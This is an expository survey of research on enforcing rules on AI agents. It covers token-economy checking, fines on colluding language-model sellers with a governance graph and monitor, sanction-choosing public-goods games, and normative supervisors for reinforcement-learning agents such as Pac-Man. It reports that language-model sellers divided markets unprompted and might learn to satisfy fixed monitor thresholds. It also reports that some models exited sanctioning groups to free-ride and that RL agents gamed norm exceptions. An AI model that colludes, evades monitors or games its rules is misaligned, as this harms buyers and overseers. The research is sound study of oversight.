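An agent might submit a bad post on purpose so that a friend can find it and collect 10 tokens. This fails because the site picks both the checker and the payer at random, so their group is as likely to pay the 10 tokens as to receive them. A group might also falsify how many tokens its members have. To prevent this, every agent keeps a record of every balance, and the system stops if any two records disagree.

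Strategic violations create a more serious problem, because a member of the group may check another member's bad post and let it through. The researchers put the probability of this at (m − 1)/n, where m is the size of the group and n is the number of agents. In a system of 1,000 agents, a group of ten has a 0.9% chance, which is below the 1% target, and the site can compensate by checking slightly more often. A group of 101 has a 10% chance, which is too high, but the site can use several checkers and publish the post only if all of them approve it. Two checkers reduce the chance to 0.99% and three to about 0.1%, though the site then needs two or three times as much checking. The formula is a little optimistic because checkers come only from the volunteers, so if all the group's members volunteer, they are more likely to check one another's posts than their share of the population suggests.

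The result covers groups that want to gain something. A single agent that only wants to do damage can halt the system by lying about a balance. The researchers point to established methods for reaching agreement when some participants lie. These methods work if fewer than a third of the participants lie, or with any number of liars if agents can sign their messages cryptographically.

An agent can also run several names at once, rather than leaving and returning. A new name starts with no tokens, but it is as likely as any other to receive the tokens that authors pay out at random. An agent with three names would therefore receive about three times as many of these tokens without checking anything. Kash and colleagues find a similar advantage in systems for trading services, where extra names raise an agent's chance of being picked for paid work. The first few names help most, so a modest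 charge for each would deter most agents. The charge should be in place early, because agents with one name lose work as others add names, which gives them a reason to add names too. In one of Kash and colleagues' examples, a system running close to its best crashed when a fifth of the agents created one extra name each.

### What the simulations tested

The proofs apply to systems with "sufficiently many" agents but don't give a number. Alechina and colleagues therefore simulated the token economy. Agents had two tokens each on average and used a threshold of 5. A fifth of posts were bad, so the reward was 5 tokens.

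In a million-round simulation with 1,000 agents, the share of agents holding each number of tokens always stayed within half a percentage point of the prediction. With 100 agents, the gap could reach almost five points, which the researchers think may still be tolerable. In a test with a very unequal start, where every agent had either no tokens or nine, the system came close to the predicted distribution after about five rounds per agent.

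In another test, the site took one token from each of five agents instead of five tokens from one. This spared agents sudden large losses, and the system settled slightly faster, but more agents had no tokens at any given time. The researchers had expected no real change and could not prove what the new distribution would be.

These results are reassuring about the supply of tokens. But the simulations, like the ring-road experiments, didn't test whether real agents would behave as the simulated ones were programmed to. The simulations also didn't measure how many bad posts got through.

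### Rules that need judgement

The mechanism assumes that a checker can tell objectively whether a post is bad and can prove it easily. A copied photograph is a good example, because anyone can compare it with the original. Without such proof, a checker could call every post bad and collect 10 tokens each time, or suppress opinions it disliked. Proof that a post breaks a rule doesn't show whether the author was justified in breaking it.

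The same four researchers had already dropped both assumptions in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (2017), which deals with sites such as Wikipedia, where reasonable people disagree about whether an article is balanced. A committee votes on each post, and the payments depend on whether a checker agrees with the majority. This is peer prediction, a way to reward honest answers when nobody can verify them. It works because people who look carefully usually agree.

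With b at 0.1 and a committee of ten, a checker who votes against the majority pays the author one token. A checker who votes with the majority receives nothing for approving a post and just under 9 tokens from the author for rejecting it. A checker who rejected everything unread would win just under 9 tokens one time in ten and lose 1 token the other nine times, for a small average loss. Approving everything unread loses 0.1 tokens on average. A checker who reads each post and judges it correctly nine times in ten earns about 0.7 tokens per post on average.

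If all ten members reject a post, its author owes about 90 tokens, and an agent that couldn't pay that much isn't allowed to post. This requirement is another form of the deposit described in the previous section and has the same drawback.

Committees are also expensive. If checkers are wrong 10% of the time, a committee of ten keeps the chance of accepting a bad post below 0.05%. But at 0.1 per check, ten checks would use up the whole value of the post, so the method only works if checks cost less. Starting with five checkers, and adding five more only if fewer than four agree, reduces the average number of checkers to about 5.5. There is still a limit to how far the error rate can fall.

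Peer prediction also allows bad equilibria. If every checker always approves, or every checker always rejects, no single checker gains by reading the posts. Alechina and colleagues expect honest checking to prevail because most members of such a community want its standards upheld. That is plausible for Wikipedia, but it relies on a motive other than earning tokens, which purely self-interested agents might not have.

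The most interesting result is that the committee model has an equilibrium in which no agent breaks the rules on purpose and every post is checked. This seemed impossible before, but the impossibility proof assumes that agents never make mistakes, and real agents are unlikely to be that reliable. In the committee model, agents sometimes post bad content that they believe is good, so checkers still have something to find when nobody is cheating. The simpler mechanism would probably work too if honest mistakes were common enough to make checking worthwhile.

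### Agents that differ or don't respond

The main model gives every agent the same costs, benefits and patience. The researchers say they can extend it to agents of different types, using earlier work on scrip by Kash and colleagues. Agents in that work can differ in how patient they are, how costly they find it to provide a service and how often they want one. The earlier work does not include a gain from breaking a rule, because no agent in it breaks one.

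Differences in that gain matter a lot. Suppose a bad post is worth 5 to one agent in twenty and 1.5 to the rest. The site assumes it is worth 2 to everyone and aims for 1% bad posts. Checking half of all posts deters the majority, but the minority can still earn 2.5 on average from a bad post. The site has to check 80% of posts before those agents become indifferent, and by then 2.5% of submissions are bad, all from the minority. Most of the extra checking falls on agents that were already complying.

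The assumption of rationality is harder to relax. Kash and colleagues show that some unusual agents do limited damage in a service-trading system. Altruists, who work for nothing, have the same effect as adding tokens, and hoarders, who collect tokens for their own sake, have the same effect as removing them. A designer can correct for both by changing the number of tokens. For agents that are faulty, or malicious in ways other than lying about balances, Alechina and colleagues expect their mechanism to get worse only gradually, but they have no proof. An agent that doesn't care whether its posts appear has no use for tokens, so it won't check other agents' posts, and the threat of losing a post won't keep it from submitting bad ones.

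The mechanism also covers only bans on single acts, such as posting a particular image, and leaves rules about sequences of acts to future work. It depends on every post passing through the site. A monitor that sees only some of what agents do may have to infer the rest, as Criado and Such (2015) propose in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*. In their example, cameras cover only some corridors of a building, and the monitor works out from later sightings which robots must have entered an occupied office. A checker in that building would have to be paid for a deduction, which is harder to prove than that a photograph was copied.

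## Fining language-model sellers that collude

The simulated cars and the token-earning agents responded to incentives because researchers programmed them to. Experiments are needed to find out whether fines work on language models, and several recent ones use sellers that collude.

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, says in *AI and collusion frontiers opportunities and challenges* (2026) that AI systems told to maximise profits may learn to coordinate even if no human intends it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that language-model sellers given innocuous instructions quickly settled on prices above the competitive level.

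### Why restricting supply pays

In a Cournot market, sellers choose how much to produce and total supply sets the price. Suppose two sellers make the same product at a cost of $40 per unit, and the price is

P = 100 − Q/2

where Q is the number of units they produce between them. If each makes 40 units, the price is $60 and each earns 20 × 40 = $800. Neither can earn more by changing its own output alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If both cut back to 30 units, the price rises to $70 and each earns $900, while buyers get fewer units and pay more for them. Each seller is then tempted to cheat. By making 45 units while the other stays at 30, it would earn $1,012.50. The restriction lasts only if sellers expect cheating to cost them more later, for example because the other seller would expand too.

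With two products, the sellers can collude by taking one each, which is called market division. Suppose seller 1 makes product A for $40 and product B for $50, and seller 2 has the opposite costs. At equilibrium, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less and 27 of the other, both prices are about $63, and each seller earns about $1,444 per round. If each instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, both prices rise to $70 and each seller earns $1,800. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, found that language-model sellers came to divide the market this way, although nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't send each other messages.

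### A prohibition and a system of fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues repeated this market with newer models in *Institutional AI* (January 2026). Three of their six configurations matched a model against itself (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three matched two different models. Each configuration ran 15 times under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime. Each seller's prompt contained an instruction to maximise its long-run profit, up to 30 rounds of market history, and the seller's own notes from earlier rounds.

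The ungoverned regime added nothing to this. The "constitutional" regime added fixed text to the prompt, which prohibited sellers from coordinating output, dividing the market or holding back production. The text also warned sellers that someone might monitor their decisions, but no penalty ever followed. The "institutional" regime used a governance graph, a published map of the standings a seller can have and the permitted moves between them.

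A seller's initial standing is Active. Evidence of collusion moves the seller to Warning, which carries no penalty, then to Fined, and as a last resort to Suspended, which bars it from the market for a period such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire after a set time. A fined seller can return to Active through clean conduct, or earn a credit with two rounds of recovery. Using the credit lowers the fine by one level and can return the seller to Active through a brief fifth standing, Credited.

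Fines start at 35% of the round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. In the example, dividing the market gains each seller about $356 per round, and a 35% fine on the round's $1,800 profit is $630. By the deterrence condition for fines, a 35% fine is enough if the seller is fined in at least 56% of the rounds in which it divides the market. A 100% fine is enough if the seller is fined in at least 20% of them.

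Two programs run the system. The Oracle, which is the monitor, searches the public record of quantities and market shares for four signs of collusion:

- both sellers change their output in the same direction at once;
- their outputs stay unusually close together for several rounds;
- one seller dominates a product;
- a seller concentrates on one product.

One program uses fixed thresholds and no language model. When the figures cross a threshold, it opens a case that records the rule and the evidence, and the published policy determines which move the case calls for. The other program, the Controller, imposes the sanction only after checking that the graph contains that move, that the seller has the right standing for it and that any waiting period is over.

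One file, the manifest, contains the graph, the fines and the timing rules. The system issues it before the sellers make any decisions and cannot alter it during the run. A separate log records every case, sanction and refused move. The system can add entries but cannot change old ones. Each entry carries a digest, a code computed from the manifest's contents, so an auditor can trace a fine to its evidence and to the version of the rules in force.

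The system directly changes a seller's quantities only when it suspends that seller. Otherwise, it influences sellers by changing their profits and putting a notice in each seller's prompt. Every round, the notice lists the seller's standing, its rival's standing and how to recover, including advice to "diversify across commodities". Fined sellers also see their penalty rate and how much they have paid so far.

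### What the fines changed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured market division by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 when two sellers split it equally and 1 when one seller has it all. Specialisation measures how unevenly a seller spreads its output over the two products, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a seller that makes only one. They compared both measures with their equilibrium values and sorted each run into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). In the example market, complete division raises concentration 86% above its equilibrium value and specialisation 267% above, which is well within tier 4.

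| Sellers | Average tier, ungoverned | Prohibition in the prompt | Graph with fines | Drop from ungoverned to graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 | 1.67 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 | 0.87 |
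| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 | 0.86 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 | 1.28 |

Half of the ungoverned runs reached tier 4, compared with 44% under the prohibition and 6% under the graph. The average tier was 1.28 standard deviations lower under the graph than in the ungoverned runs (Cohen's d). Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The prohibition made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini's average tier rose under it.

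Runs of the same configuration tend to resemble each other, so the researchers also counted each configuration as a single observation. All six improved under the graph, which gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairs. But the six configurations use only three models, so the evidence is narrower than 90 runs per regime might suggest.

A bigger problem is that the measures track which seller makes what, and the Oracle fines sellers for much the same thing. Sellers could therefore score well by spreading their output without making the market any better for buyers. The researchers recognise that sellers may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds. The recovery rules are also lenient. One requires concentration to be no higher than 0.65, which a market passes even if one seller has 77% of a product. In the example market, that would still count as moderate collusion.

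Division also doesn't always raise prices. Many sellers in the original study settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. In the example, this puts 85 units of each product on sale at $57.50, below the equilibrium price, yet the tiers would class it as severe collusion.

The profit figures raise the same doubt about the new experiment. Ungoverned sellers earned $79,829 per pair over an average run, and the published figures imply that a pair at equilibrium earns about $2,889 per round, as in the example. One sample notice comes from round 25. If all the runs lasted at least that long, the average ungoverned pair earned at most about $3,190 per round, far below the $3,600 from complete division. If they lasted 28 rounds or more, it earned less than the equilibrium profit. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the institution discouraged specialisation, but much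 weaker evidence that it protected buyers. Average profits fell to $66,815 per pair under the graph, but the researchers attribute part of the drop to the fines.

The researchers acknowledge several limits, including a market with only two sellers, no contracts, no private information and no way for new firms to enter. They want tests with three or more sellers, open communication and more models. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) also criticises this line of work for its two-agent markets and fixed protocols. But it says the experiment proved that strict enforcement is required to curb collusion. That claim is too strong, because the experiment compared only one system of fines with one prohibition.

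Collusion may also break up without any fines. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models compete on price. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one seller cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less market data. Three patient sellers charged 36% more than the competitive price, but five charged only 3% more. A result from a two-seller market may therefore overstate how much enforcement a larger and more varied market needs.

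### Separating the fine from the notice

Sellers under the graph got fines, regular feedback and advice together, so the comparison with the prohibition can't show how much each contributed. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, came closer to separating these effects. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds, and Garra scored the last 50 rounds on an index that is 0 at the competitive equilibrium and 1 at the monopoly price.

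With a prompt that tended to produce high prices, the sellers averaged 0.57. A warning that an authority was monitoring the market lowered this to 0.24. In another condition, Garra left out the warning and deducted damages, which grew as overcharging continued, from the sellers' profits. The sellers received only the reduced profits and no information about the formula, yet their average fell to 0.08. A search of their notes for words such as "penalty" and "fine" found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator.

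Each condition had only seven runs and Garra used a single model, so the gap between 0.24 and 0.08 could partly be chance. The significance tests compare two prompts within each condition, not the remedies with each other. Still, the result suggests that changing an act's payoff can work without any explanation to the agent. The largest effect came from adding a third seller that set random prices, which pushed prices below the competitive level.

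Prompts do work in some settings, so the Cournot experiment doesn't show that they are ineffective in general. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, although the same model divided the Cournot market more when a text prohibited it. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) reports on 5,280 simulated episodes in which a written constitution and an enforced technical guard both reduced violations to zero. A prohibition's effect seems to depend on its wording, the model and how much the model would gain by ignoring it.

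### What a sanction requires of the agent

A fine gives an agent a reason to comply only if the agent notices the loss, connects it to what it did and prefers to avoid it. The behavior of Garra's sellers suggests that noticing the loss is enough, even if the agent doesn't know that anybody imposed it. But those sellers had 300 rounds to learn and could see up to 100 rounds of history. An agent that is fined once, at the end of a long task, has much less to learn from.

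A seller may not connect a fine to the act it punishes, even when the fine is large and the notice is clear. Under the graph, sellers received 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one of these. If the sellers had understood the system from the start and found division unprofitable under it, there would have been few fines. The sample notices may help explain why there were so many. A seller under review learned from them that financial penalties were possible, but not how large they would be or which figures would trigger them, so it couldn't have worked out the cost of a violation in advance.

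According to its round 25 notice, one GPT-5 Mini seller had paid $3,028.20 in fines, most recently $1,442 in round 11. That total exactly matches three fines of 35%, 75% and 100% on a steady profit of $1,442. Fourteen rounds after losing a whole round's profit, the seller still had no clean rounds to its credit. Its conduct brought no gain even before the fines, since $1,442 is slightly less than it would have earned at equilibrium. This is only one seller, but it doesn't seem to have been weighing the gain against the penalty.

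A fine also changes nothing for an agent that doesn't value money, a possibility Bulling and Dastani's model already allowed for. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, claim that changing the payoffs can make good behaviour each agent's best response "regardless of internal preferences". That can't be right as stated. In the Cournot experiment, the prompt gave sellers a reason to value money by telling them to maximise profit. A shopping assistant told only to find a rare book might have no use for it.

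### Agents that choose whether to face sanctions

Unlike the Cournot sellers, who couldn't leave the market that fined them, the language models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) could leave a group that fined them. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joins one of two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into the group's pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so a selfish agent contributes nothing, even though everyone does best when everyone contributes.

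One group has no sanctions. In the other, members can spend tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment takes away 3. A free rider gains about 15 tokens by keeping all 20. If each of the other six members spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18 and be worse off.

| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
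|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did but almost never punished anyone. Its cooperation therefore can't have depended much on actual punishment, and might not last if a selfish agent joined the group. GPT-4o never punished anyone. The o3-mini agents always joined the group with sanctions and contributed the same middling amount whatever happened. The o1-mini agents mostly chose the group without sanctions, and some explained that contributing nothing there would maximise their payoff.

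OpenAI had trained o1-mini and o3-mini to reason at length before answering, and the researchers conclude that this kind of training can make cooperation worse. The pattern is striking, but it comes from models of early 2025, and two of the nine model settings were run only once. The problem of exit seems more likely to last. Agents that calculate well have the most reason to avoid a market with fines, so a platform that lets sellers choose between markets may lose the sellers that the fines would have deterred.

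### Calculating and imitating calculation

The o1-mini agents' argument is sound game theory, but it also appears in many textbooks. A model may write it after working out the payoffs, or because such arguments usually accompany such games, and its written reasoning can look the same either way. A better test is to see what changes its choices. They should change with the payoffs, and not with wording that adds no information, if the model is calculating, whereas a model that imitates calculation should choose according to the kind of problem it appears to face, even when the payoffs favor a different choice.

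In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a test of this kind on Qwen 2.5 models, using a similar ten-round contribution game. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as a calculating player might. But a selfish player that calculates would also stop contributing in the last round, because nobody can respond afterwards. The models kept contributing, even when the prompt identified the last round. Teo concludes that they retrieve a response to the type of game rather than working one out. The study is a working draft on fairly small models. Teo also cites a benchmark of 25 models whose cooperation did collapse in the final round, but those models may have retrieved that response too, since it is a textbook answer.

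The pricing experiments suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1 responds both to payoffs and to how the task is described. Garra used two prompts that both told sellers to maximise long-run profit. The first added that they should not undermine profitability, while the second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that lower prices lead to more sales. Without regulation, the index was 0.57 under the first prompt and −0.17 under the second. Fish and colleagues, who wrote both prompts, found that sellers given the first already understood that lower prices lead to more sales, so the second added little information. Prices also fell when Garra kept the wording the same and deducted damages.

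Imitated reasoning can still affect what a model does. Fish and colleagues rewound finished simulations and replaced a seller's notes with text expressing concern about price wars. When they restarted the market, the seller charged more.

Raising the fine or catching more violations should deter a model that calculates, but it may have little effect on one that imitates, for which a differently worded notice could matter more. The Cournot comparison can't show which kind its sellers were, because it didn't vary the fines and the notices separately.

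Models also respond differently to the same rule. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, 2026) tested three kinds of oversight on pairs of language-model sellers: recording their prices, asking them once to revise a price, and vetoing it. None of these is a fine, and a veto blocks the act altogether. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. Requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below that price, while GPT-5.4 mini stayed above it under every kind of oversight.

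The researchers attribute these differences to each model's "theory of the rule", which they inferred from its private notes. DeepSeek treated the price cap as a target to exceed, while GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a limit to stay just below. In its notes, Claude described the lower price as something it had discovered about the market. A regulator that tested only one of these models would have chosen the wrong intervention for at least one of the others.

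### Testing the model and the institution together

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argued that researchers should evaluate the "model-in-institution", because agents that each behave well alone can still do harm together. They distinguish sanctions from the features that make sanctions understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. The governance graph has most of these features, through its notices, rising fines and credits, but the main experiment tested them only together. The position paper proposes varying the models, group makeup, enforcement method and ways to repair a breach. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) likewise treats principles from human institutions as hypotheses to test on AI agents, since they may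 not carry over.

The argument is persuasive, but it calls for a lot of testing. Three models, three markets and four systems of enforcement make 36 combinations, and a new version of any model adds 12 more. A platform can reduce the work by starting with the combinations it plans to use and repeating the tests whenever it changes the model, the notice or the fines. GPT-5 Mini's results show why testing the model alone isn't enough. Its average collusion tier was 2.93 with no rules, 3.60 with a written prohibition and 2.07 with fines, and none of these figures could have been predicted from the other two.

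## An outside supervisor for agents that cannot weigh norms

Language models respond unevenly to fines, but some agents can't respond to them once they are in use. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a score. The result is a policy, a function that picks an action for each situation. If training has stopped, deducting points doesn't change how the agent acts.

Designers can instead deduct the points during training. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) object that this doesn't guarantee compliance and that the agent must be retrained whenever the norms change. They leave the agent's policy unchanged and add a normative supervisor, a separate program that checks the available actions before each move and passes only the compliant ones to the agent.

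They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each of the 97 food pellets it eats in a maze and 500 for finishing them all, and loses a point per step. Touching either of two ghosts normally ends the game and costs 500 points. But when Pac-Man eats one of two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared", and it can eat them for 200 points each. In the "vegan" version, eating a ghost violates a norm, so as many as 800 of the 2,170 points available depend on violating it.

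### Checking one move

The policy only chooses between moving north, south, east or west and stopping, so the supervisor needs rules about which moves count as eating a ghost. Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells north, in row 5.

1. The supervisor receives both positions, the fact that the ghost is scared and a list of possible moves.
2. The ghost is one step from the cell just north of Pac-Man, so it counts as within range to the north.
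3. Moving north when a scared ghost is within range counts as eating it, so the ban on eating ghosts becomes a ban on moving north.
4. The supervisor removes north from the list and passes on the rest.
5. The policy picks the remaining move with the highest predicted score. If it values north at 300 points, east at 120 and stopping at 100, Pac-Man goes east.

The ghost moves at random and might have gone elsewhere, but the supervisor is deliberately cautious and treats any move that could reasonably lead to a violation as a violation.

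An outside supervisor achieves regimentation as long as the agent has at least one lawful move left. The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another. Because the norms are separate from the agent's policy, a designer can change them without retraining the agent.

### When every move breaks a rule

Pac-Man sometimes gets caught in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. Even stopping may count as eating, because a ghost can walk into it. When no move complies, the supervisor scores each one:

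score = norms applied − norms defeated

The supervisor scores a move by assuming it is obligatory and repeating its reasoning. Any norm against the move then counts as defeated, and any norm requiring it counts as applied. The supervisor forwards the highest-scoring move, or lets the policy choose if several tie.

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from its tests in which one scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and the other was just round a corner to the north-west. Going east, going west and stopping all broke the ban. The researchers then added a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so standing still. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when the agent violates another norm, like a driver's duty to stop after causing a crash. Going east or west now broke two rules,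 while stopping broke one, so the supervisor gave the agent only the option to stop.

Counting violations is simple, but it gives every norm the same weight. Suppose a taxi can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a continuous line and exceeding the speed limit. That breaks two rules, so hitting the pedestrian could give a lower count if it breaks only one. The count also depends on how the rules are written, since splitting one rule into two doubles its weight.

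Weighted penalties avoid some of this. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that schedules hospital nurses. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 points plus 1 for each missing nurse, and the penalty for ignoring a nurse's preference is 3. A shift that is two nurses short therefore has a penalty of 7, which is more than ignoring two preferences (6) but less than ignoring three (9), and somebody still has to decide whether that tradeoff is right.

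### Results, and where the rules failed

The first tests ran 100 games per condition. A "hungry" policy that had learned to eat scared ghosts ate an average of 1.7 per game without the supervisor and none with it. The 2022 tests used a policy with more training and ran 1,000 games per condition.

| Rules enforced on the hungry policy | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
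| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79 (all orange) |
| Eat no ghosts or power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, and stay out of the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The supervisor prevented about 98% of violations of the ban on eating ghosts and hardly affected the number of wins. Neufeld and colleagues found from its records that nearly all the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was trapped between two ghosts. The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it can't stop Pac-Man from walking into a trap.

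The last two rows show the results of adding rules to prevent traps. Pac-Man can win without eating a power pellet, but the policy didn't account for the new ban. It kept recommending a move that the supervisor blocked, and its second choice was sometimes to stop, which could leave Pac-Man standing still until a ghost caught it. The widest ban made winning impossible because it also covered food pellets that Pac-Man needed.

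Rules can also miss a case. In an early test that protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man still ate it once in 100 games. The researchers found that if Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell together, the game makes the ghost scared after Pac-Man has moved but before working out who eats whom. The ghost wasn't scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule applied. The 2021 paper compares this to an agent that acts unethically because it cannot recognise that the act is unethical. A person in that position would have a good excuse, but the supervisor would repeat the mistake until somebody added a rule.

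Exceptions bring a different risk, because an agent may learn to exploit them. In one variant, Pac-Man could eat any ghost once it had broken the ban. It committed 55 violations in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain ban. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra rewards taught the policy to get into situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. The rise in violations is small enough to be chance, but the mechanism is plausible. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studies a similar problem called "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms. For example, a taxi that may speed only with a sick passenger on board might learn to look for sick passengers.

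One remedy is to use the supervisor during training as well. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) takes this approach. The agent may choose any action, but it loses points if the supervisor would have blocked that action. This penalty is a sanction, and it can work because the agent is still learning.

### Explaining a choice between violations

The supervisor already works out which norms each move would break, so a program can turn that reasoning into an explanation. Neufeld and van Berkel do this in *Normative Narrator* (2026) with contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why this action and not that one?"

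Their example is a simulated taxi. A passenger asks to go east to a hotel, but a hurricane has started and the taxi heads west. The explanation first lists the facts and norms that bear on each move:

- A hurricane counts as an emergency, and in an emergency the taxi must be somewhere safe or, failing that, heading there.
- A taxi with a passenger must be at the destination or, failing that, heading there.
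- West leads towards a shelter, which counts as heading towards safety.

Going west and going east each break three norms. Either way, the taxi is not yet safe and not at the hotel. Going west also means it is not heading to the hotel, and going east means it is not heading towards safety. Going north breaks three norms too, so counting violations is not enough to choose among these three directions.

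The program then compares the values that the norms promote. Getting to shelter promotes Safety and delivering the passenger promotes Duty, and the designer has ranked Safety higher. Going east or north would serve Duty at the expense of Safety, while going west would do the opposite, so the taxi goes west.

This is a justification for breaking the duty to the passenger. It also gives the passenger specific claims to dispute, such as whether there was a hurricane or whether the shelter was safe. The designer could have avoided the conflict by writing an exception for emergencies. The researchers had written one, but removed it to create the example.

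Across 100 simulated trips with the program, the taxi never failed to head for safety when it should have, compared with about seven failures per trip without it. But the taxi delivered its passenger on only 55% of trips, down from 98%, partly because it waited at safe places until time ran out. That may be the right result in a hurricane, but the figures don't show how much of the waiting was necessary.

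Neufeld and van Berkel illustrate the explanations with this one case and didn't test them on users. Merhout and Inclezan tested theirs on 12 people. When someone asks why a nurse called Zelda has a certain Saturday off, their program makes a new schedule without that day off and reports which policies the new schedule breaks. Here, the new schedule breaks the policy of starting Zelda's days off on a Saturday.

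Nine of the 12 said this explanation made sense straight away, and three wanted more information. A second question asked why a nurse called Howard was not on the day shift. Nine again understood the explanation immediately, the other three understood it after rereading, and five wanted more information.

According to the second explanation, every possible schedule with Howard on that shift would break a policy. The program hadn't established this. It stopped searching after failing to find a better schedule within five seconds, so it could have missed one that broke no policy. The survey measured whether people understood the explanations, not whether the explanations were true.

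A similar gap separates the supervisor's reasoning from the learned agent's. When the supervisor leaves only one move, its explanation accounts for the choice, but when it leaves four, it can explain only why north was unavailable, not why the policy ranked east highest. Its explanation can even cite a reason that played no part in the choice. A second Pac-Man policy, the "safe" one, avoided all ghosts because its training didn't distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones. In the first tests, which had no supervisor, it ate only about 0.05 ghosts per game. If somebody added the supervisor and asked why Pac-Man had turned away from a ghost, "eating ghosts is forbidden" would be a poor answer. To explain the move faithfully, the system would at least have to record which move the policy ranked highest before the check and whether the check changed it.

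### Agents that apply the sanctions

A supervisor has to be part of the agent's control loop, which isn't possible when many owners run their own agents. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) has the agents enforce norms themselves. It proposes NPL(s), a programming language that represents norms and sanctions separately, so the agents can consider the circumstances before applying a penalty.

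In one example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails, a sanction rule creates a fine unless she is in an emergency. A second norm then gives another agent, Bob, two seconds to collect the fine. If he doesn't, a further rule requires his removal from the system.

In an emergency, the system can still record Alice's violation but cancel her fine. The example doesn't specify who establishes that there is an emergency, and if Alice can declare one herself, she never has to pay. The system also relies on the environment to remove Bob automatically, which is where Grossi and colleagues expected the chain of enforcers to end.

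Yan and colleagues applied the language to the control software of a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt and milk. Each filling station has one agent that runs it and another that controls its valve, and a separate agent assigns the orders. The station's agent checks each bottle and, if the valve's accuracy record becomes too poor, tells the valve's agent to adjust its estimate of the flow. After three consecutive failures, it tells the valve's agent to clean the valve. After five, the agent that assigns orders stops using the station and requests a manual repair.

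These sanctions correct the probable cause of the error or take the equipment out of use, so they don't require the valve to dislike being punished. That makes sense for an agent that is mistaken rather than greedy. The sanctions do require the agents to carry out their orders, and Yan and colleagues assume that they will. The researchers leave tests on the real plant to future work, so there is no evidence yet that these sanctions improve filling. They also leave out the roles of checking whether sanctions work and revising the norms.

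### Which design suits which agent

A supervisor suits an agent that has a short list of possible actions, sensors that reliably detect whatever the norms refer to, and an owner willing to install the supervisor. The agent doesn't need to understand the norms or have a reason to obey them. This makes a supervisor attractive for controlling a machine, and perhaps for checking a few risky acts by a language model, such as payments, because it is hard to predict how the model would respond to a fine. Checking everything a language model writes would be much harder, because there is no short list of possible sentences.

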